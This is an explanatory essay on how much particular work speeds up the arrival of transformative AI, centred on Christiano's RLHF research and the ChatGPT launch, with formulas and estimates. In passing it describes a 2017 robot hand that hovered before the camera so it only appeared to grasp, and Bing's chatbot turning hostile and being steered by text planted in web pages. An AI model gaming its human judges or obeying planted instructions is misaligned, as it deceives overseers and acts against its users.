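# What counts as accelerating AI: shortened timelines and the difficulty of measuring them

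## What it means to accelerate AI

In debates about the risks of advanced AI, accelerating AI means making transformative AI arrive sooner. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The research group Convergence Analysis uses this definition of TAI in *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, and says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence might qualify. A company, research paper, chip factory or government grant accelerates AI if TAI arrives sooner because of it, whatever the people behind it intended.

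People in the field call a forecast of the arrival date a timeline, or more often "timelines", because a careful forecast spreads its probability over many dates. Forecasts differ from one another and change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American policy research organisation, found prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the same question had produced in 2022. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. Changes in the wording of a question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. An acceleration of a few weeks would not show up in forecasts that vary this much, so estimating one requires reasoning about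 causes instead.

There seems to be no canonical definition of accelerating AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worried about "the arrival date of superintelligence" and asked whether publishing research freely would bring it closer, but he did not define acceleration. The clearest early definition comes from the safety researchers Hobbhahn and Räuker, whose *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* (around 2022) "loosely" defined acceleration as whatever makes AI development or capabilities advance faster, "i.e. shortens TAI timelines". A revised version, *How harmful are improvements in AI*, kept almost the same wording. The "i.e." is somewhat doubtful, since it equates a faster pace with an earlier date, and one can occur without the other. Most other writers use the idea of acceleration without defining it.

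### The formula and what it leaves open

Written as a formula, the acceleration due to a project P is

acceleration(P) = E[T without P] − E[T with P]

where T is the date on which TAI arrives and E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways things might go, weighted by their probability. If TAI would have come in June 2035 on average without the project and comes in March 2035 with it, the acceleration is three months. A negative number means that the project delayed TAI.

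The mean is only one way to summarize a spread of possible dates as a single date. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that TAI arrives in 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2050, and a project would move the later date to 2045 without changing the earlier one. The mean moves three years earlier, from 2042 to 2039. The median, the date by which the probability first reaches one half, moves five years earlier, from 2050 to 2045. The chance of TAI by 2035 stays at 40%, so someone who cares mainly about the next decade would see no acceleration. The mean also has no finite value if there is any chance that TAI never arrives, so people often talk about medians even when their arguments are about expected values.

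The date "without P" is a harder problem, because nobody will ever observe that world and the formula doesn't specify how to construct it. If a research team had never formed, its members might have left the field or done similar work for another employer, and its funders might have kept the money or backed a rival. Hobbhahn and Räuker remark that it is easy to claim someone else would have found the same technique, but "hard or impossible" to evaluate the claim.

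Because that world is so hard to construct, people often use an earlier forecast in its place. If the median forecast was 2040 last year and is 2036 now, they say that timelines have shortened by four years. This baseline is convenient because it is already on record. But comparing against it measures only how far events differed from what forecasters expected, not what caused the difference. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts in general have a related problem, since a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. They would like forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the timeline changes under a different level of investment, and the formula requires an answer to that kind of question.

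An estimate of acceleration also depends on how far one follows a project's consequences. Convergence Analysis describes several feedback loops in society at large that a project can feed: AI products earn money that companies reinvest in research, better scientific tools improve the next round of research, and competition pushes firms and governments to spend more. Each further step along the chain adds to the estimate but makes it less certain. Some effects may even slow AI down, since a startling product may attract investors but also persuade a government to regulate. Two people who agree on everything a project did in its first year can still differ tenfold in their estimates of its acceleration if only one of them counts later effects.

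### A faster rate is a different thing

In ordinary English, acceleration is a rise in speed, and many reports on AI use the word to mean more progress per year. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, distinguishes this kind of "speed-up" from an "advancement". His subject is the value of human civilisation over time, v(t), but the same mathematics applies to any curve of progress. An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount, δ, giving v(t + δ). A speed-up compresses the curve to v(γt), with γ a little above 1, so the lead it produces keeps growing. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

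People conflate speed-ups and advancements, and mostly have advancements in mind, according to Ord's forum summary of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Acceleration in the AI debate is an advancement of one particular milestone. Anyone who claims to have changed the rate of progress also has to consider whether the speed-up was going to happen anyway. If it was, Ord argues, causing it now only makes it start earlier, so the whole effect is an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, which happened independently in at least five parts of the world.

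Progress can speed up without changing the forecast date of TAI if the forecast already assumed the speedup. For example, a forecaster at the start of 2024 thinks that TAI is 12 units of progress away. The field covers one unit a year, and the forecaster expects AI coding tools to double that rate from the start of 2026. Two units in the first two years leave ten, which take five years at the doubled rate, so the forecast is the start of 2031. If the rate doubles in 2026 as expected, the forecast doesn't change. But without the tools, the last ten units would take ten years and TAI would arrive at the start of 2036, so the tools bring it forward by five years.

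| Rate of progress from 2026 | TAI arrives | Shift against the 2024 forecast | Acceleration due to the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year (no tools) | January 2036 | 5 years later | none |
| 1.5 units a year | September 2032 | 20 months later | 3 years 4 months |
| 2 units a year (as forecast) | January 2031 | none | 5 years |

In the middle row, the field moves faster than it ever has, and the tools bring TAI forward by more than three years. The forecaster still has to push the date back, because the tools helped less than expected. So a reader who hears about the doubled rate of progress at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 has to check what their own forecast already assumed before changing it.

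### Effects and purposes

Another usage defines acceleration by a project's purpose. "Capabilities research" is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, and it is usually contrasted with safety or alignment research, which aims to make systems do what people want. Many arguments about who is "accelerating" are about who does capabilities research. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), staff of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, argued that their main worry was deliberate capabilities work that its backers defend as useful for alignment, rather than the side effects of ordinary safety work. This usage is appealing because purpose is visible in a grant application or job advert and fits ordinary ideas about blame, and because applying it doesn't require estimating what would have happened without the project.

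A project's purpose is a poor guide to its effect on when advanced AI arrives, though, because a capabilities project that fails accelerates nothing and a safety project can accelerate quite a lot. Hobbhahn and Räuker wrote their definition with the second possibility in mind, and their main example is an alignment researcher who accidentally finds a more efficient way to train models. Showing that something works can be enough to accelerate AI. They cite the view of EleutherAI, a collective that releases open language models, that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, happened the moment OpenAI published the paper. A member of EleutherAI replied under Hobbhahn and Räuker's revised post that the collective's contribution was very small, since its models were far behind the frontier. Both sides were arguing about effects, and neither thought that EleutherAI's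 good intentions settled the matter.

If acceleration is judged by its effects, many groups contribute to it, including chip makers, investors and companies that launch popular products. Brundage (2015) noted in *Modeling Progress in AI* that better hardware allows larger networks and more training data, and speeds up the search for better algorithms by letting researchers run more experiments. Investors pay for the chips and the researchers, and popular products attract investors. One commenter on the Conjecture post guessed that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines, with the rest coming from things like cheaper computing power, experience with products and a growing pool of trained people. If that is roughly right, counting only work intended to advance AI misses most of what shortens timelines.

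It is unclear whether some actions speed up or slow down AI development. Bostrom thought that a single developer who published more openly would probably speed the field up a little, because others could build on the work and would duplicate less of it. But a rule requiring every developer to publish would also cut the profits that firms make from keeping ideas to themselves, and firms might then spend less on research. He could not say whether such a rule would speed up or slow down the field overall.

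People use this definition, even though it covers so much and is hard to apply, because they care about when TAI arrives. Convergence Analysis argues that the arrival date determines which policies and safeguards people can have in place before TAI. Bostrom argued that faster development would leave less time to work out how to control very capable systems. He also thought that safety work would be fairly open whatever happened, so extra openness would help it less than it would help other work. From this point of view, losing a month of preparation to a chip breakthrough is as bad as losing a month to a reckless laboratory.

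People who want AI sooner also need to measure how far its arrival date moves. Bostrom observed in 2017 that almost 1% of the human population dies each year, so even a modest shift in the date matters greatly to anyone who puts people now alive first. His later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), goes much further. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The definition of acceleration is neutral because it covers only how far the date moves. Whether the move is welcome depends on views about how hard alignment is and whose interests count.

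### Replaceability and overhang

Most disputes about the size of an acceleration come down to two considerations. The first is replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work soon anyway. If a team publishes a method one year before anyone else would have found it, the direct effect is a speedup of at most about a year. The second is that progress also depends on chips, data and money, whose supply does not depend on the method, so the effect on transformative AI (TAI) is normally smaller.

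Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied the same thought to investment. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and his estimate of how far that work moved timelines depends heavily on replaceability. In a comment under his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he said that it makes more sense to ask how many dollars of investment an event moved forward, and by how long, and that crediting the event with some number of billions is misleading.

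The Conjecture writers thought this view was far too comfortable. They argued that research is not an efficient market, because few people work at the cutting edge and an idea that looks obvious in hindsight can go unused for years. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They said a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of it years before the big laboratories took it up, and that the delay slowed progress drastically. A commenter disputed nearly all of this, saying that researchers inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had next to no effect on timelines. I do not see how either side could prove its case, which is typical of arguments over replaceability.

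Replaceability also makes accelerations hard to add up. Suppose one team would finish a method in January and another in March, and nobody else would manage it for two years. Without the January team, the method would come two months later. Without the March team, it would still come in January. Without either team, the world would wait two years. Each team could truthfully say that it made little difference, even though together they made a large one. The Conjecture writers warned that if every alignment researcher excused small contributions in this way, the contributions would quickly add up.

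Whether an early breakthrough speeds up later progress depends on how technology advances. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, described two simple models. In the first, the underlying trend depends only on time and individual advances scatter around it, so an early breakthrough doesn't change later dates. In the second, there is no trend to return to. Advances come at random and their gains last, so a big one brings every later milestone closer. In the group's preliminary data, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That fits the second model better, since under the first a lull should follow. The commenter warned that the dataset was small and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

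Overhang is capability that existing models, chips or methods could deliver but nobody has yet drawn out. Christiano argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they found out. On this view, drawing out an overhang early makes progress faster now and slower later. A commenter defending the view suggested that making AI seem a year more advanced today might bring transformative AI forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and training people also take time. The commenter added that safety work would neither gain nor lose overall if a year close to transformative AI is worth twice as much for it as a year now.

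The Conjecture writers replied that nobody can draw a clean line between using up an overhang and discovering a new capability. Another reader pointed out that the effect of closing an overhang depends on the case. If an overhang is the only thing that separates the world from AGI, closing it brings AGI at once. At the other extreme, a button that made several years of research happen instantly and then stopped all research for the same number of years would change what people know in the meantime but not when AGI arrives. Real cases fall in between, and the benefit of closing an overhang depends on the world not using the new capability, or the excitement about it, to go faster afterwards.

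### Turning extra input into days

Estimates of acceleration often start from a percentage. Somebody works out that an event raised investment or computing power by a few per cent and wants to know how many days that is worth. If the input grows exponentially at rate g, a short derivation gives the answer. Start with

I(t) = I₀ · e^(gt)

and raise the input permanently by a fraction x. The new curve is

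(1 + x) · I₀ · e^(gt) = I₀ · e^(g · (t + ln(1 + x)/g))

The right-hand side is the old curve, read at a later time. The field therefore reaches every level of input earlier by

Δ = ln(1 + x) / g

An input that doubles every year has g = ln 2, about 0.693. For 3% more input, ln(1.03) is about 0.0296, and dividing by 0.693 gives 0.043 years, or about 16 days.

That result assumes the input drives all progress, but usually it drives only a share s. Suppose the logarithm of capability grows at a total rate r, of which the input contributes a · g, so that a · g = s · r. Increasing the input by a fraction x adds a · ln(1 + x) to the logarithm, which the field would otherwise have taken a · ln(1 + x)/r years to gain. That time equals s · ln(1 + x)/g, the earlier result multiplied by s. If s is one half, 3% more input saves about 8 days.

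| Permanent extra input | Days gained if it drives all progress | Days gained if it drives half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3 |
| 3% | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 50 | 25 |
| 100% | 365 | 183 |

One half is a reasonable round number for hardware's share of past performance gains. Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace which found, across several domains, that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware, which puts hardware's share between a half and two thirds. The study predates large language models, and the two shares were never fully separate, since faster hardware also helps researchers find better algorithms.

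The formula agrees fairly well with one expert's guess. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5% increase in total AI investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. The formula gives 10 to 26 days if investment drives all progress and 5 to 13 days if it drives half. He added that the answer depends on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth feeds on itself, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter.

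The result depends on several assumptions. The input has to keep growing at the same rate until TAI arrives. In a slower-growing field, each extra per cent shortens timelines by more, so with a doubling every two years the 16 days become 31. A unit of input also has to have the same effect wherever it goes, which is doubtful for money. The person arguing with Christiano guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a dollar spent on AI applications shortens timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on AGI research. Other inputs must not change in response. Finally, the rise has to be permanent. If progress depends on all the money ever spent, and spending doubles yearly, spending 3% extra for a single year raises the total by 1.5% at the end of that year, which shortens timelines by about 8 days. The lead falls to 4 days a year later and 2 days the year after that. Christiano likewise put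 the effect of a one-year rise at under a week.

The most contested assumption is that progress is exponential. Conjecture drew a graph in which a small push early on the curve brings catastrophe much closer, and explained it by compounding, since two billion dollars of extra investment now, growing at 20% a year, becomes far more than two billion in ten years. Readers pointed out that this confuses amounts with dates. The extra money grows, but so does everything else, so on an exponential the lead in time stays the same. One commenter suggested measuring how much someone shortened timelines by estimating how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The push in the graph looked small but was about a full doubling of progress, all at once.

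Compounding does matter if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose the rate of progress rises with the square of capability, as it might if better AI systems did more and more of the research. Capability then approaches infinity at a finite date, and the time left is inversely proportional to the current level. A 3% jump in capability cuts the remaining time by about 2.9%, which is 106 days if TAI is ten years away and 11 days if it is one year away. Under that model, an early push has a far larger effect than a late one, and the table above would badly understate that effect. Convergence Analysis found serious arguments for and against the claim that AI improving AI would produce such growth. Sceptics point to bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

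## Research on learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2020

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on it between 2017 and 2020, and it later became the main method for preparing language models for release. Paul Christiano, who led much of that work, has published an estimate of how much he shortened AI timelines, and people who think the work did harm have responded in detail.

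### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high score, or reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that produces the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the program learn the rule from people instead. The program begins by acting at random. Every so often a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score R that fits the person's choices, on the assumption that

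P(the person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. The first program then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and the cycle repeats with new clips. With a language model, people compare two pieces of text instead of clips.

The method required people to judge less than 1% of the program's interactions with Atari games and simulated robots. In a demonstration that accompanied OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. Staff also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

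### Why safety researchers wanted it

OpenAI worked on the method with DeepMind's safety team and presented it as a step towards safe AI. People who write goals by hand often use a simple stand-in for what they want, or get the goal slightly wrong, and a system that pursues such a goal can behave dangerously. With this method, people only have to say which of two behaviours is better, so nobody has to write the goal down.

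Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it to do what people rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble because people can't always judge the consequences of an action. For example, in the 2017 work, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. His longer-term plan was to get the basic version working so that people could move on to fixes, such as having AI systems help the human judges.

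Language models seemed the most important place to try learning from human feedback. An early prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported the team's first results. Human judges preferred the model's summaries to those of models trained only on examples, and even to human-written summaries, but not to the first three sentences of the article copied out by a program. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported summaries that beat both human-written ones and those of much larger models trained only on examples. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

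### Christiano's defence

By early 2023 ChatGPT had made language models famous, and some people in AI safety argued that RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF then mattered little to AI companies' profits, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious faults. He argued that RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that by then it would also be more certain that someone else would have developed it.

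He also expected safety research to generally have small side effects on capabilities, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because adding more people to a research area at the same time brings diminishing returns. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this, but thought that most people making the accusation had not looked at them.

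He argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang that would only make later progress more abrupt, and he applied the same argument to spending. If people hold back spending today, they leave room for a sudden rise later, and he would much rather see transformative AI (TAI) come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one. He also thought that keeping AI bad at doing what people want was a strange way to delay it, like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

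These arguments weaken each other. If imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, avoiding RLHF would have left only a small overhang, since companies would have got most of the benefit from imitation. If RLHF drew out much more capability than imitation could, the overhang argument is stronger, but the work also accelerated AI more. Christiano can still fairly say that the harm is limited in either case.

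### A few days

Readers drew very different conclusions from the post, and much later Christiano added a footnote with numbers. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress but not among the top 10. He guessed he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps cut timelines to powerful AI by a few days.

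The arithmetic is correct, since four years is 1,461 days and 0.3% of that is 4.4 days. At 0.2% the answer is 2.9 days, and at 0.5% it is 7.3. These figures apply if his percentage refers to all progress towards powerful AI, including progress in chips and data. If it refers only to research, and research accounts for half of all progress, 0.3% is about two days.

The ranking is compatible with the percentage. If he ranked 100th and contributed 0.3%, the 99 people above him each contributed at least as much, so the top 100 together sped up progress by at least 30%. If he ranked 11th, the top 11 together sped it up by at least 3.3%. Neither total is absurd, so the ranking doesn't narrow the estimate much.

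The estimate covers Christiano's part in training OpenAI's early language models as well as RLHF, so the estimate for RLHF alone would be lower. He wrote in the discussion that the big argument for a harmful effect was that safety-minded people had helped train language models, not the RLHF work. But if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, the estimate should include a share of the investment that ChatGPT attracted, and people disagree widely about how much that was.

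Christiano conceded that a few days is in some sense a big acceleration for one person to cause, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it. He still did not think it was a major harm, because so little work to reduce the risks of AI was happening in any given week of 2018.

### Whether a small gain grows

Conjecture, the London AI safety company, replied in February 2023 with *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, which argued that small early gains compound. If they do, a lead of four days in 2020 could be a lead of months by the time TAI arrives.

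Conjecture's own example, a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion growing at 20% a year, shows why this doesn't follow. If the field already has $100 billion growing at the same rate, then after ten years the extra money has grown to $12.4 billion and the rest to $619 billion, so the extra money is still 2% of the rest. A field growing at 20% a year takes about 40 days to grow by 2%, so the discovery puts the field about 40 days ahead both at the start and ten years later.

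Even if better AI attracts more money and helps with the research, that feedback alone does not change a lead measured in days. Suppose that RLHF put the field four days ahead at the end of 2020, and that later progress depends only on what the field has achieved so far. Without RLHF, the field would reach the same point four days later, then attract the same investors and make the same discoveries with the same delay. This is true whatever the shape of the growth curve, although faster-than-exponential growth changes how many days a 3% jump in capability is worth.

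A lead grows only if the early gain sets off feedback that the same gain would not have set off later. For example, a surprise might draw in investors who stay for good and would otherwise never have come. If that permanently raised the growth rate of investment by 0.3% of its value, the lead would be about one day after the first year and 11 days after ten years. Ord calls this a speed-up. Claiming a permanent rise like this goes much further than Conjecture's graph of a small early push.

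Conjecture's writers came closer to defending such a claim in the discussion under their post. They argued that the field did not have to build large, general language models. If GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, had not drawn attention to the gains from scale, researchers might now be working on symbolic systems, or on many small networks that each solve part of a problem. In that case, an early success could decide which path everyone takes and shift the arrival date of TAI by far more than the time it saved. This argument applies much more to the early language models than to RLHF, a method for training existing models. When readers asked for equations, the writers said that the graph was only an illustration and that nobody understands progress well enough to model it well.

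A four-day lead in methods may also shrink to one or two days if chip production and the training of new researchers proceed on their own schedules.

### Whether small accelerations add up

Conjecture's warning that small accelerations add up matters more if many people have an effect the size of Christiano's. If 100 people each shortened timelines by 4.4 days over four years, and their effects were additive, the total would be 440 days.

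One commenter, arguing on Christiano's side, suggested that safety research as a whole adds about A × B to the rate of AI progress. Here A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers, and B is how much a safety researcher accelerates capabilities relative to a capabilities researcher. The commenter put A at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research, and B at about 10%. Many people in the safety community seemed to think that B was nearer 100%, and that good alignment work had about ten times the effect of ordinary capabilities research. The table shows the total acceleration from four years of safety research under each view.

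| Effect of a safety researcher relative to a capabilities researcher (B) | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 15 days | 5 months |
| 1,000% | 5 months | 4 years |

The bottom right-hand figure would mean that safety researchers had produced as much progress as everyone else combined, which is hard to believe. The top row supports Christiano's general point that the side effects of safety research are small. But he estimated that he alone accounted for a few tenths of a percent, and the top row gives only 0.1% to 1% for the whole safety community. Either he was very unusual, or the commenter's value for B is too low for the people who worked on language models in those years, or both. The commenter had 2023 in mind, when many more people worked on AI than in 2018, so one person's share was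 smaller.

### What an overhang gives back

In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano estimated the size of the overhang effect. He guessed that if the world slowed AI development by a year, it would later lose half of that year, and maybe two thirds, because researchers would make the easy gains faster once they resumed. If the same fractions apply in reverse to RLHF, an acceleration of 4.4 days shrinks to between 1.5 and 2.2 days. His guess was about 2023, so it is only a rough guide to earlier years.

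If half of the time lost to acceleration is regained later, acceleration breaks even when a year close to TAI is worth two years today. If two thirds is regained, it has to be worth only one and a half. A commenter in the Conjecture discussion thought that most of the safety community's work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. On that view, faster progress was probably good for safety until around GPT-3 in 2020 and probably bad afterwards. Conjecture put the turning point at about GPT-2, in 2019. If the commenter is right, accelerating AI did no net harm during nearly all of the early RLHF work, compared with about half of it if Conjecture is right.

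The commenter added that failing to think of RLHF is a particularly poor way to slow AI down, because the idea is fairly obvious and needs no factory. People would adopt it quickly once they saw the need, whereas a shortage of chips would take years to make up. This seems right, and it is the best reason to think that avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI only slightly.

Conjecture objected that nobody can tell closing an overhang apart from discovering a new capability, and RLHF illustrates the difficulty well. Ziegler and Lowe's model beat much larger models, which could mean either that RLHF uncovered skills the smaller model already had or that it added something that would otherwise have required a bigger model. For the arrival date, the label matters less than how quickly others would have made the same gain and how many new people and how much money the early demonstration brought in.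 Conjecture also had a worry unrelated to dates. It argued that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, and so compared every advance to rolling a die that gets more heavily weighted against us each time.

### Whether others would have done it

All these estimates assume that RLHF, or something as good, would have been developed fairly soon anyway. Conjecture's doubts about the efficiency of research apply to this assumption, and it added that researchers at the cutting edge faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. It still allowed that something as easy to find as RLHF would perhaps have been found eventually.

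Learning from human feedback was not new in 2017. Researchers had been teaching programs this way since at least 2008, and OpenAI acknowledged earlier systems in its announcement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* cited other work from 2017 and 2019 that trained dialogue systems on human preferences. In the 2023 interview, Christiano said that RLHF was going to happen at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration".

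Christiano's most persistent critic in the discussion said that between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The critic also remembered Christiano and others saying earlier that their RLHF work might well not happen without them, and thought that they couldn't now call it inevitable. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undone. He had wanted it done before it was commercially important, so that safety researchers could start on the next problem sooner. Without him, he said, someone would have done it when it began to matter for products.

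I think Christiano is probably right about this, but his answer shows that the acceleration depends on what others would have used in 2022, when RLHF began to matter for products. If companies had only had imitation learning then, the time they would have lost depends on how well imitation works.

The evidence on imitation is mixed. Ziegler and Lowe's result counts against Christiano, since a model trained on human judgements beat much larger models trained on examples. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) supports him. It describes a method in which people write comments on a model's summaries, the model revises them, and the researchers train it on the best revisions, without reinforcement learning. After training with only 100 comments, the model produced summaries that human judges preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT,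 a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Each figure had a margin of error of about five points. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because that method was tuned for summaries and InstructGPT was a general-purpose model.

The critic saw another test in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was released in early 2023 and became hostile to users. An outside writer had guessed that Microsoft used only supervised training, and on that basis the critic argued that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Others replied that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it badly. It also read web pages, so users could steer it by planting text in them. The episode is weak evidence, but it supports another commenter's reasonable guess that RLHF helps only modestly with giving good answers and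 rather more with avoiding bad ones. Companies care a lot about bad answers when they decide whether to release a product.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, probably gave the most informative answer. In 2024 Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for adjusting its models. Schulman thought one could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning if GPT-3.5 had been available, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. People would have had to correct the model's own answers over several rounds, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning and would have been "non-trivial". This substitute would have taken more work than Christiano implied with "nearly as well", but a company that knew it was worth doing could probably have managed it in months.

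Training methods since 2023 mostly support the view that the particular technique was replaceable. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same formula for those choices as the 2017 work. Developers have also replaced many of the human judges with AI models, a change that Christiano says his team had discussed at the time. From 2024 companies also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason through hard problems. That stage needs no human judgements because a computer can check the answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests.

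These methods do not show how long the field would have taken without RLHF, because the people who developed them already knew that it worked. Direct preference optimisation began as a simplification of RLHF. Training on checkable answers requires software that can run reinforcement learning on large language models, and Irving's team at OpenAI had to build much of its own in 2018 and 2019. This method does seem more independent of RLHF, since reinforcement learning is much older and a program passing or failing a test is an obvious source of reward. Even so, RLHF research may have helped bring forward models that learn to reason without any human feedback.

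## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on its GPT-3.5 language model, on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. In early 2023, Christiano estimated that the launch would make transformative AI (TAI) arrive one to four weeks sooner, while Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

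The exchange began as an argument about RLHF in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. By his figures, RLHF would account for four to eight weeks, compared with the few days Christiano later estimated for all his work at OpenAI. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead.

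### Ten billion dollars

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He expected most of the money to come from Google's internal budgets and from investors in the rest of the industry.

Christiano thought this was far too high. In his view, ChatGPT made such an impression because language models had become much better than most people realised. It was also easy to try, and OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, while earlier models were mostly for software developers. But he thought people would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, its next model, so it was unreasonable to treat the $10 billion as money that nobody would otherwise have spent.

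When asked about total investment in AI, Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest staying inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He was very unsure of the upper figure because he didn't know how much of its revenue Google put into AI or how much Tesla and governments were spending.

Habryka then guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on how well AI products do. That means $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation is due to products, and $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. He thought this share was about right for the biggest AI product in years, and that even 40% would not have been crazy, since the largest success in a field often accounts for a big part of the total. When the UBS estimate came out, he raised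 his figure for ChatGPT's impact by half.

### From dollars to weeks

The breakdown removed much of the disagreement. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and he was happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment, defined that way, by 2 to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole release, since he thought it had other accelerating effects too.

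He did not show a calculation, but the conversion formula Δ = ln(1 + x)/g gives similar numbers if investment doubles every year.

Yearly doubling is a little fast for the period that followed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, which makes g about 0.542. Most of that spending goes to data centres, equipment and other buildings. The table illustrates how the growth rate affects the answer, and it assumes that all AI investment grew at the rate shown.

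| Extra investment | Yearly doubling, investment drives all progress | Yearly doubling, drives half | 72% growth, drives all | 72% growth, drives half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 days | 5 days | 13 days | 7 days |
| 5% | 26 days | 13 days | 33 days | 16 days |

The last column is very close to Christiano's one to two weeks, so his guess is consistent with a simple model, but the model takes the $10 billion as given.

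Habryka accepted the method but changed the inputs. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, whereas most AI investment goes to applications. He guessed that a dollar spent on applications shortens timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on AGI, so he multiplied the effect by 3 to 5.

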